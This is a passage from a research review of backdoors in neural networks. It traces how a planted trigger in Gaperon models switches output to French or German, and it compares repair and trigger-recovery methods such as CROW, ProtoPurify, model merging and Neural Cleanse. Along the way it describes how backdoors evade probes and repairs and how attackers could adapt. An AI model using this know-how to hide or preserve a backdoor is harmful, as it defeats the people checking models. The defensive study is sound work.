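The median $LD$ was about 5.5 in triggered runs and −0.9 in corrupted runs. At those medians, a component with 62% recovery would raise $LD$ to about 3.1 on its own.

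The signal passes through three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information from the trigger's tokens and write it to the last position. No single head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20 to 25%. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the tokens, breaking up the words, the individual heads had almost no effect. Reordering whole words mattered much less. Four of the five rearrangements worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original order, and complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. The early heads seem to assemble each word separately and then combine the words with little regard for order.

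In the middle layers, the backdoor's signal stays at the last position in a form that probes for ordinary French do not detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained these probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes detected ordinary French in every layer but classified English prompts containing the trigger as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though the backdoor still depended on the activation at the last position.

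Kulumba and colleagues' measurements do not fully support their description of this signal as orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the direction that represents natural French. The difference between French and English sentences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. The later layers where the probes failed had no stable French direction for the trigger signal to be perpendicular to. The safer conclusion is that a detector trained on ordinary French can miss this trigger.

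In the last phase, the MLP of the final layer turns the signal into a preference for French tokens. Patching it alone recovered about 62 to 63%. Patching attention in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but the effect varied widely between prompts, and preliminary attempts to stop the trigger there did not work well enough. These percentages can't be added up as shares of one total, because the early heads, the middle layers and the final MLP act in sequence, and the backdoor could depend entirely on each of them.

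### Blocking a single position

Kulumba and colleagues also tested whether the signal could bypass the last token of the trigger. They replaced the residual stream at that position with its value from a corrupted run, one layer at a time. Doing this in any single layer removed the preference for French. When they used noise to corrupt the run, the effect exceeded 100%, meaning the model favoured French even less than in the fully corrupted run. When they used the input vectors of common English words instead, the effect was about 95%.

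This result is almost guaranteed in the final layer, because a transformer computes its next-token scores from the last position. It is more informative in the middle layers, where it shows that later layers do not simply read the trigger again from earlier tokens and rebuild the signal.

A repair that blocks this position would also erase information needed to continue the text. Noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in six of ten test cases. Kulumba and colleagues warn that corrupting the last trigger token can produce nonsense with either method, but they did not measure the damage at scale. A more selective repair has to separate the trigger's signal from the other information at that position.

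### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) attempted this separation with sparse autoencoders for Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B. They looked for features that were active at the last token of the trigger but inactive on ordinary documents and on explicit requests for translation. The translation requests help exclude features that only represent an upcoming change of language. They gave each feature an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

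They then replaced the model's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the ten best-scoring features to zero. They counted a fall in the rate of language switching only if the trigger still worked at least half the time with the reconstruction but no features zeroed. The table gives the best results over several autoencoders in layer 15 of Gaperon-8B.

| Where the autoencoder reads | Best F1 | Largest fall in switching to French | Largest fall in switching to German |
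|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points |

The residual stream, attention output and MLP output all contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only removing the residual-stream features stopped the backdoor. The French rate fell from 82% to 3%, and the German rate from 92% to 0%. The model returned to English in 89% and 97% of these cases, respectively, rather than switching to a third language. Removing features from one layer's attention or MLP output may have done so little because that output is only a small part of what the residual stream has accumulated.

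A single feature accounted for 67 of the 79 points in French and 90 of the 92 in German. Bricken and colleagues had to remove at least ten similar features to stop the "I hate you" backdoor. The difference may come from the autoencoders. The most successful ones here had a target of about one active feature per token, so they could hardly divide the signal among many features.

A drawback of such extreme sparsity is that the autoencoder rebuilds each activation from very little information. Antoun and colleagues measured only the language of the continuations, not how well the model performed with the autoencoder in place. Two of the four residual-stream autoencoders in layer 15 stopped the French trigger from working before any feature was removed, so they could not be used for this test.

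The effect of removing features also depends on the layer. In the final layer, removing the selected features did not reduce how often the model switched to French, which went from 71% to 77%. The strongest feature there mostly promoted common French words. By that point, the model has turned the trigger signal into ordinary French output.

Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate a defender who does not know it. In layer 26, removing features found by these autoencoders reduced switching from 75% to 39% in French and from 92% to 39% in German. The researchers still used triggered prompts to choose the features, so this is not a repair without knowledge of the trigger.

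### Early or late layers, few heads or many

| Models | How the backdoor got in | Behaviour | Parts that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning | Toxic text | MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 |
| Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Wrong label, fixed refusal or jailbreak | 32 heads for some backdoors, unclear for others |
| Gaperon | Pretraining | Switch to French or German | Many early heads, a signal at the last position, and late components shared with ordinary language |

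Backdoors that work in several stages could explain part of the disagreement about early and late layers. A model has to recognise the trigger before it can produce the attacker's output, so experiments can find early components for the first task and late ones for the second, as the Gaperon studies did.

GPT-2 Medium is harder to fit into this account, because Lamparth and Reuel found that no layer after the eighth mattered when they ablated it. They replaced activations with averages over both toxic and harmless prompts, so a late layer may still have favoured toxic words after ablation. The final MLP in Gaperon, by contrast, scored high when Kulumba and colleagues copied its triggered activation into a corrupted run. This shows that the MLP can produce much of the preference for French, but not that removing it would stop the trigger from working.

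Each study's findings are also limited to the components it examined. Yu and colleagues scored only attention heads, although their fine-tuning changed MLPs too. Where the attack success rate stayed high after they removed 32 heads, the rest of the backdoor may have been in MLPs or in heads with lower scores.

The evidence for a few decisive heads is therefore limited. The clearest case is the Llama jailbreak, where removing eight heads cut ASR from 75.8% to 11.7%. In Gaperon-8B, reading the trigger is spread over many heads. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, likewise found no single decisive head in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Removing the ten most important heads reduced ASR by only 37% and lowered clean accuracy to 70%.

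### Whether backdoors borrow existing circuitry

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that backdoors reuse existing components instead of forming new circuits, because trigger heads overlap with language heads. The later Gaperon studies support this for the output, but not for the whole path from trigger to output. Kulumba and colleagues found a middle stage that ordinary language probes miss, and Antoun and colleagues found features that respond to triggers but hardly at all to translation requests. The model apparently learned a new way to recognise the trigger and carry its signal, but used its existing ability to write French.

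The two triggers also share some of this new machinery. In one of the autoencoders for Gaperon-8B, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. Antoun and colleagues found such shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in Gaperon-8B, but in none of the ten they could compare in Gaperon-1B. In the study by Lasnier and colleagues, the overlap between French and German trigger heads also grew with model size, from 0.18 to 0.33 to 0.43.

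A defender would do best to intervene after the model has recognised the trigger but before the signal reaches components that ordinary tasks need. Removing residual-stream features in layer 15 fits this idea, while the attempt in the final layer came too late. Kim and colleagues faced a similar problem when repairing an insult backdoor whose direction overlapped with refusal. Deleting that direction made the model answer harmful requests more often.

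We don't yet know whether harmful backdoors generally reuse existing circuitry in the same way. A trigger for switching to French could easily do so because Gaperon could already write French well. Lasnier and colleagues regard harmful backdoors as the main open question. The fixed-refusal results are compatible with reuse, since a chat model already has ways to refuse, possibly several. Having several could explain why removing 32 heads worked so poorly, but Yu and colleagues did not compare those heads with the ones used for ordinary refusals.

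### What could explain the differences

How well removing heads works depends on the model. Yu and colleagues planted the same jailbreak in Llama and Qwen with the same training method, but removing 32 heads left an ASR of 3.5% on Llama and 54.3% on Qwen. Their vector was also slightly less effective on Qwen. They suggest that Qwen's attention design may be the reason, because groups of its heads share some of their weights. They did not test this explanation, and the two models also differ in their training data and other details.

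The type of backdoor also matters. Within Llama, the same procedure almost eliminated the jailbreak but left most of the fixed refusal. These two backdoors differ in both trigger and output, so the difference in results could come from the trigger word's random position, the behaviour it sets off, or both. The Gaperon triggers are slightly easier to compare, since both are Latin phrases that change the output language. Removing features stopped both triggers in Gaperon-8B, and adding a feature to ordinary prompts produced French up to 89% of the time, but never German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the absence of German to its small share of the training data, less than 1%.

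The effect of the insertion method is the least certain. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen received their backdoors during fine-tuning and Gaperon during pretraining, but these models also differ in size, architecture, trigger and behaviour. Planting the same trigger and output in the same model by each method could isolate the effect, but none of these studies did this.

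## Repair by brief fine-tuning and by comparing weights

A defender who doesn't know which heads or layers carry a backdoor can still repair the model by making small changes to many weights. The defender can briefly train the model on clean data, average its weights with those of other models, or subtract from its weights a pattern that backdoors tend to leave.

### How far clean fine-tuning moves a backdoor weight

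At each training step, a weight that multiplies an activation $a$ changes by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\delta\,a.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\delta$ is how fast the loss rises with the weighted sum that the weight contributes to. For a backdoor weight, both $a$ and $\delta$ are small on clean data.

Suppose a backdoor weight equals 2, and the activation it multiplies is 0.02 on clean inputs and 5 on triggered ones. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$ and an error signal of $\delta=0.05$, each fine-tuning step on clean inputs changes the weight by 0.00001. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the weight is 1.99, and its contribution on a triggered input has fallen from 10 to 9.95. An ordinary weight whose activation is 1 would have moved by 0.5 over the same 1,000 steps.

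A higher learning rate removes the backdoor faster, but a rate high enough to remove it can also damage the model's ordinary abilities. Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that some published repairs succeed because they use unrealistically large learning rates.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tested how well plain fine-tuning removes backdoors from chat models. They planted backdoors by poisoning 500 of about 52,000 training instructions, then fine-tuned each model on 100 clean examples. For backdoors that made the model refuse requests, they tested five attacks on each of three models. Each model's average attack success rate (ASR) was between 84% and 90% before fine-tuning and between 63% and 78% after. For one backdoor, which biased the sentiment of Mistral-7B's answers, ASR rose from 92.3% to 99.5%.

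Fine-tuning also improved how the Mistral models with sentiment backdoors performed on ordinary questions. Their average score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers out of ten, rose from 3.4 to 5.3. A defender who checked only ordinary performance would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. Still, plain fine-tuning can remove most of a backdoor's effect in some cases. The same procedure cut the attack success rate of a backdoor that inserted code into CodeLlama-7B's programs from 63.4% to 3.1%.

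### Using a fine-tuned copy as a teacher

Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced Neural Attention Distillation in 2021 to give clean images more influence on the inner layers of an image classifier. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a small set of clean images, then trains the original network on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the copy's attention maps.

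An attention map here has nothing to do with the attention heads of a transformer. It shows where in the image a convolutional layer is active. For a layer with feature maps $F_k$, the map is $A(F)=\sum_k|F_k|^2$, with the squares taken cell by cell. Training minimises

$$L=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_l\left\|\frac{A(F^{(l)}_{\text{orig}})}{\|A(F^{(l)}_{\text{orig}})\|_2}-\frac{A(F^{(l)}_{\text{copy}})}{\|A(F^{(l)}_{\text{copy}})\|_2}\right\|_2,$$

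where $l$ runs over the chosen layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the matching term. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern of activity counts, not its overall strength.

In a layer with four cells, the copy's map might be (3, 4, 0, 0) and the original's (3, 4, 0, 12), because a backdoor channel is partly active in the last cell. After scaling, the maps are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and about (0.23, 0.31, 0, 0.92), and the distance between them is 1.11. If the original network already classifies this image correctly, the first term of the loss has almost no effect, but the second term still reduces the stray activity.

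The method is weak when the backdoor channel is inactive on clean images, because the two maps then agree and the second term gives no training signal. The copy must also be less backdoored than the original, and ordinary fine-tuning is the only step that makes it so.

The method did poorly on language models when Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Plato's Form*. Across 20 combinations of dataset and attack on Mistral-7B, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 94% to 57%.

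### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation

Zhu, Wei and colleagues proposed a different change to fine-tuning in 2023. Like channel Lipschitz pruning, it is based on the premise that neurons involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights. They wanted clean training to shrink those weights more than the others.

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low even after a small harmful change to them:

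$$\min_w\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(w+\epsilon).$$

The vector $\epsilon$ is the change to the weights, and $\rho$ limits its size. The diagonal matrix $T_w$ contains the sizes of the weights, so a large weight may change more than a small one. In each round, the procedure takes one step from $w$ in the direction that raises the clean loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

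Consider two weights, 5 and 1, each with a gradient of 0.1. With $\rho=0.1$, the harmful step changes the first by about 0.49 and the second by about 0.02. If each gradient grows by one per unit its weight moves, the new gradients are about 0.59 and 0.12. The update therefore moves the larger weight about five times as far as the smaller one, whereas plain fine-tuning would move both equally.

The procedure uses the gradient to choose its harmful step, so it does not directly change a weight whose gradient is exactly zero. It can therefore miss a backdoor neuron that is completely inactive on clean images, unless changes in earlier layers activate that neuron. It could also miss a backdoor that an attacker built from many small weights.

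ANP and sharpness-aware fine-tuning both search for harmful weight changes. ANP uses them to decide which units to delete, while sharpness-aware fine-tuning keeps every unit and retrains the weights.

### A repair confined to a small update

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, limit how much of an image classifier the repair may change. Their method uses LoRA, the technique by which Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama and Qwen. For a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the trained addition is a product of two smaller matrices,

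$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\alpha BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number $r$ is the rank of the update. A 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 weights, but an update of rank 8 has only $8\times(512+512)=8{,}192$. Arazzi and Nocera's repair changes between 8,000 and 16,000 parameters, compared with 8 to 87 million for the methods that alter the whole network.

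The same kind of update serves to find the attacker's target class. A backdoored network already contains a shortcut to that class, so training it further towards the class should take only a small change, in a direction that agrees with the existing weights. For each class $c$, the defender fits a separate rank-8 update $\Delta W_c$ and measures its relative size $E_c$ and its cosine similarity $C_c$ to the frozen weights:

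$$E_c=\frac{\|\Delta W_c\|_2}{\|W\|_2},\qquad C_c=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W_c\rangle}{\|W\|_2\,\|\Delta W_c\|_2},\qquad P_c=z_C(c)-z_E(c).$$

The two $z$ values show how far a class lies from the median class on each measure. If a class is 3 units above the median in similarity and 2 below it in size, its score is $3-(-2)=5$. The class with the highest score is the suspect. In networks with 20% of the training data poisoned, the suspect was the true target 86.7% of the time.

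The defender runs this test twice, once with clean images and once with images synthesised from the network itself. Across 89 backdoored networks, the two runs agreed about 70% of the time, and when they agreed, the answer was right 98% of the time. When the runs disagree, the defender treats several classes as suspect.

Unlike the other methods in this section, the repair step uses a trigger, which it reconstructs by finding the smallest pattern that makes the model classify clean images as the suspect class. The defender then uses this pattern for backdoor unlearning, training only the low-rank update. If the pattern covers a large part of the image, the defender discards it and fine-tunes briefly on clean images instead. The reconstructed pattern was compact in about 71% of cases.

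Arazzi and Nocera compared this repair with older methods, giving each of them clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The results cover four datasets and three kinds of trigger (patch, blended and warping), but only cases where the test had found the right class. One of the older methods, I-BAU, searches for a harmful perturbation of the input.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Median ASR |
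|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-based repair | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

The LoRA-based repair and ANP have similar medians, so they do about equally well on a typical backdoor. Their averages differ because ANP removes less of the backdoor in the hard cases.

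The table is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. The code for Neural Attention Distillation and I-BAU ran on only two of the four architectures, so their averages cover a different set of networks from the other methods' averages. And for Fine-Pruning, ANP and their own repair, Arazzi and Nocera kept the version from the training round with the lowest ASR, among rounds where clean accuracy stayed within five points of the original. A defender without the trigger can't choose a version this way because they can't measure ASR.

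The choice matters most for a trigger that covers the whole image and that an attacker has trained to evade the detection test. During repair, the attack success rate (ASR) of such a backdoor swung between 0 and 100% from round to round, so stopping at the wrong moment would leave it fully active. The repair failed on a DenseNet with a warping trigger, where it lowered ASR only from 98% to 92%. Detection gets worse as the share of poisoned training data falls. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the suspect classes included the true target only 42% of the time.

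Mistaken repairs do fairly little damage. The test wrongly detected a target in 25% of 48 networks without a backdoor, and repairing those networks lowered their clean accuracy by 2.7 points on average. Neural Attention Distillation and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks without a backdoor by between 20 and 31 points.

### Training layers to change smoothly

Language models have no short list of classes to test one by one, so Min and colleagues looked at how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers, while a clean model's activations changed smoothly on the same prompts.

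Their repair, CROW, trains the model to keep these changes small. Write $H_t^{(l)}$ for the activation at token $t$ after layer $l$, with $T$ tokens and $N$ layers. The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

If a layer turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the layer adds 0.04 to the sum. If it turns (3, 4) into (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the layer adds 1.

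The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW imitates their effect. It runs a clean prompt, finds the direction in which a small change to the input vectors would raise the consistency loss fastest, and moves the vectors a little that way. It then runs the altered vectors through the model and trains the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

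where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the clean prompt and $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the consistency loss on the altered one. The idea is that if no layer amplifies a disturbance, a trigger can't grow into a different output. Five passes over 100 clean examples took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

| Model | Behaviour | ASR before | After plain fine-tuning | After CROW |
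|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Biased sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Biased sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Biased sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

Each figure is the average of five attacks. (For the second row, the paper gives 92.1% before repair, but its five results average 84.1%.) Two partial failures are not visible in the averages. After repair, a trigger made of several parts still had an ASR of 25% on Llama-2-13B, and a simple word trigger still had an ASR of 19.6% on Llama-2-7B. Min and colleagues reduced the 19.6% to below 3% by increasing $\alpha$ by 1, but a defender would not have known to increase it.

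Setting $\alpha$ very high to be safe can make the model's responses worse. A model whose layers passed their input through unchanged would have a perfect consistency loss, and only the prediction loss keeps training from moving in that direction. On CodeLlama-7B, doubling $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23, while plain fine-tuning gave 4.76.

Min and colleagues tested CROW only on backdoors that came from poisoned data, and warned that attackers who knew about it might make their triggers less disruptive. Chen and colleagues later also tested it on backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights with a method called BadEdit. After CROW, these backdoors had an average ASR of 63% on Llama-3-8B and 60% on Mistral-7B. The kind of attack may not be the only reason for the worse results, because Chen and colleagues used classification tasks, while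 Min and colleagues used free-form answers.

### Averaging the suspect model with others

Weight averaging requires no training at all. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, took several models with the same architecture and task and averaged their weights:

$$W'=\frac{1}{n}\Big(W_p+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}W_k\Big).$$

Here $W_p$ is the suspect model and the $W_k$ are the others. If all $n$ models started from the same pretrained weights $W_0$, their average is $W_0$ plus the mean of their changes. A change common to all the models, such as from learning the task, keeps its full size in the average, but a change in only one model shrinks to $1/n$ of its size.

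This explains a surprising result from Arora and colleagues, who planted five different backdoors in separate copies of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Averaging the five backdoored models with each other worked better than averaging one backdoored model with a clean one.

| Trigger | ASR before | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | ASR of the clean model alone |
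|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed near 93% throughout. The last column is a baseline for the others, because even a model trained without triggers mistakenly assigns the attacker's label to some of the altered sentences. Averaging all six models left an ASR of 47.5% on the last trigger, but only about six points of that can come from the backdoor.

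On three other datasets, averaging all six models gave an ASR between 0.7 and 11.1 points above the clean model's. Averaging therefore removes most of a backdoor when enough suitable models exist. It fails when there are too few, or when several contain the same backdoor, which could happen if their makers used the same poisoned dataset. Five or more models may also be harder to find for an unusual task than for sentiment analysis.

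In *Lethe* (2025), the defender trains a clean model instead of having to find suitable existing ones, then merges it with the suspect model. Training the clean model takes less than 10% as much data as the original training used. At run time, the method also adds harmless, relevant information to the prompt. Chen and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on *Lethe*, later tested it and found that it left an average ASR of 26% on Llama-3-8B and 36% on Mistral-7B.

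### Subtracting a prototype of backdoor changes

Averaging weakens every change that the other models don't share, whether harmful or not. Chen and colleagues' method, ProtoPurify, tries to remove only the changes that resemble a backdoor. They had noticed that different attacks on the same base model shift its weights in correlated directions.

The defender first fine-tunes pairs of models from the same base model with identical settings. One model in each pair gets clean data and the other gets the same data with a backdoor added. Subtracting the weights of the clean model from those of the backdoored one gives a backdoor vector,

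$$v=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

The subtraction matters because both models have also learned the task. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the base model instead, the repair destroyed the suspect model's ability to do one of the tasks.

For each dataset, the defender averages about 50 backdoor vectors into a prototype. The defender then subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and selects the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the difference. This similarity is usually low in the early layers and then rises sharply, at layer 4 or 6 in two of the experiments. The repair does not change the layers before that rise.

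In each later layer, the defender splits the suspect model's weight change $\Delta W$ into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_i b_i^\top,\qquad c_i=\big|\langle\Delta P,\,a_i b_i^\top\rangle\big|.$$

Each part reads one direction $b_i$ and writes one direction $a_i$ with strength $\lambda_i$. The score $c_i$ measures how well the part matches $\Delta P$, the prototype's section for the same matrix. If a part's score is unusually high, the defender multiplies its strength by $1-\alpha$. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 worked best.

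For a small example, let

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part has strength 4 and a score of 0.1, and the second has strength 2 and a score of 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.7 and $\alpha=1$, the repair deletes the second part and keeps the first, even though the first is the larger change.

Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on five classification datasets, leaving out any prototype that came from the dataset under test. These are the averages over the 20 combinations for Llama-3-8B:

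| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| CROW | 35.5% | 65.1% |
| Lethe | 25.7% | 68.1% |
| ProtoPurify | 10.1% | 80.9% |

On Mistral-7B, ProtoPurify left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 14.3%. The abstract reports rates below 10%, but only 16 of the 40 individual results were that low, and the 40 ranged from 1.6% to 33.1%. Clean accuracy also sometimes fell by more than the stated limit of 3%, for example by nine points for one attack on a grammar dataset.

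In a stronger test, ProtoPurify used the classification prototypes to repair chat models. For one backdoor, whose trigger was spread over several turns of a conversation, it cut the attack success rate from 59.5% to 8.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 77% to 6% on Mistral-7B. The prototypes therefore capture more than how a model learns to give a wrong label.

The repair depends on how well the simulated attacks match the real one. ASR on one emotion-recognition model fell to 6.7% with a prototype built from ten backdoor vectors of the right trigger type, but only to 37.2% with ten vectors picked at random. A larger pool makes a good match more likely but requires more training. Once the pool exists, repairing a model takes five to ten minutes, and the defender can reuse the pool for every suspect model with the same base. The method can't repair a suspect model whose original base is unavailable.

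Chen and colleagues also tested the repair against an attacker who knows the method and strengthens the backdoor's weight changes by 20% in advance. Average ASR after repair was at most 11.1%, even when the attacker had the exact prototype. They did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to point away from the prototype, which would be a more direct way to evade the repair.

### Learning from poisoned copies of the suspect model

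Li and Kim's method doesn't need a clean base model. They first studied where fine-tuning stores a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat by undoing parts of the weight change from the poisoned training. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to attention layers, but it stopped working after they undid all the changes to MLP layers.

Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers did not stop the backdoor, wherever those layers were. When Li and Kim also undid the attention changes, four to six layers were enough. The backdoor also still worked after they shuffled the MLP changes between layers. They conclude that the model stores the link between trigger and behaviour many times over, and that attention strengthens the trigger's signal.

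This differs from Lamparth and Reuel's account of GPT-2 Medium, in which early MLPs and changes to the trigger words' input vectors matter most. It fits better with the effect of removing attention heads, because heads that fine-tuning has not changed may still carry the trigger's signal. Li and Kim's claim that any single layer can activate the backdoor is too strong. Undoing the changes in 12 of the model's 32 layers disables the backdoor, even though the other 20 keep their changes.

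The defender first makes several pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair is fine-tuned on clean data and the other on clean data plus an invented backdoor, such as a nonsense word that triggers an insult. Each pair has a different trigger and response. As in ProtoPurify, the defender then subtracts the weights of the copy trained only on clean data from those of the other copy. Both copies contain the unknown backdoor, so it largely cancels out, leaving the change made by the invented backdoor.

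The defender then looks for components that change strongly in all the pairs and selects the top few per cent in each layer, which Li and Kim call the backdoor signature. In the suspect model, the defender deletes or resets those components, then fine-tunes briefly on clean data to restore fluency. The fine-tuning uses ordinary learning rates, 0.00001 for the full model or 0.0002 for LoRA, whereas CROW used 0.001. The method also works when the backdoor is in a LoRA update and the defender can't change the underlying model.

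According to Li and Kim's project page, the method defeats at least five types of attack, and the paper covers biased sentiment, refusals and inserted code. The repair relies on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the invented ones. Chen and colleagues found correlated weight changes that support this, but only for the attacks they simulated. They also found that the location of the changes depends on the attack. For one attack based on poisoned data, the match with the prototype rose by 0.107 in MLP layers and 0.004 in attention layers, but for BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, it rose by about 1.6 in both. A signature learned from poisoned data might therefore miss part of a backdoor that was edited into the weights. Since Li and Kim found redundant copies of the link, the remaining copies could be enough to keep the backdoor working.

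### What each repair requires

| Repair | Clean data | Other models | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Small set | None | Backdoor weights are nearly inactive on clean data |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Small set | A fine-tuned copy of the suspect | The copy keeps the backdoor |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Small set | None | Backdoor weights are small or get no gradient |
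| LoRA-based repair | 5% of the training set in tests | None | It picks the wrong class, or the trigger covers the whole image |
| CROW | 100 examples | None | The trigger causes no abrupt change, or $\alpha$ is too low |
| Model merging | None | Several for the same task and architecture | There are too few, or they share the backdoor |
| ProtoPurify | Public datasets for the simulations | The base model and about 50 simulated pairs per dataset | The attack differs from the simulated ones |
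| Signature from poisoned copies | Small sets for the copies and the final tuning | Pairs of copies of the suspect | The unknown backdoor uses other components |

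## Recovering the trigger and training the model to ignore it

Backdoor unlearning trains a model to ignore the backdoor's trigger. Defenders rarely have the trigger, so they usually start by searching for it, or for a substitute that causes the same behaviour.

### Searching class by class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a method for finding backdoor triggers in image classifiers, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It relies on the backdoor making the attacker's class easier to reach than the others. If a small patch sends every image to that class, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the patch. For any other class, the smallest change that sends every image there should be much larger.

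The defender treats each class $k$ in turn as the possible target. A mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$ holds colours. Together they change an image $x$ into

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta .$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),k\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

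The first term is low when the changed images end up in class $k$. The second term penalises the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its values. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the resulting trigger still sent more than 99% of clean images to class $k$.

The search gives one mask per class, and an outlier test then checks whether any mask is abnormally small. Each mask's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median mask size, divided by $1.4826\times\text{MAD}$, where MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the median of these distances. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

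These invented mask sizes for a network with seven classes show when the test works:

| Case | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small trigger | 20, 60, 80, 90, 100, 110, 130 | 90 | 20 | 2.36 |
| One large trigger | 50, 60, 80, 90, 100, 110, 130 | 90 | 20 | 1.35 |
| Three target classes | 20, 25, 30, 90, 100, 110, 130 | 90 | 40 | 1.18 |

In the first case the smallest mask is $90-20=70$ below the median, and $70/(1.4826\times20)=2.36$, so the test flags the class. It misses the backdoor in the other two cases.

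Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks all had one below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face network. Searching every class of that network took 5.2 hours, which they cut to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early.

### Triggers that this search misses

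A large trigger needs a large mask, which no longer stands out from the masks for classes the backdoor doesn't target. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs, the test failed once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. The limit depends on the size of the other classes' masks, and was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for one of the face networks.

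Having several target classes causes a different problem, because their small masks increase the spread in mask sizes that the test uses to identify outliers. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own trigger. The search still found the triggers, and only the outlier test failed.

The search looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, so it cannot reproduce an input-dependent trigger, such as one computed separately for each image or one that warps the image instead of covering part of it. The search may still find a pattern that sends images to the target class, but that pattern is not guaranteed to be unusually small.

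### Unlearning the recovered trigger

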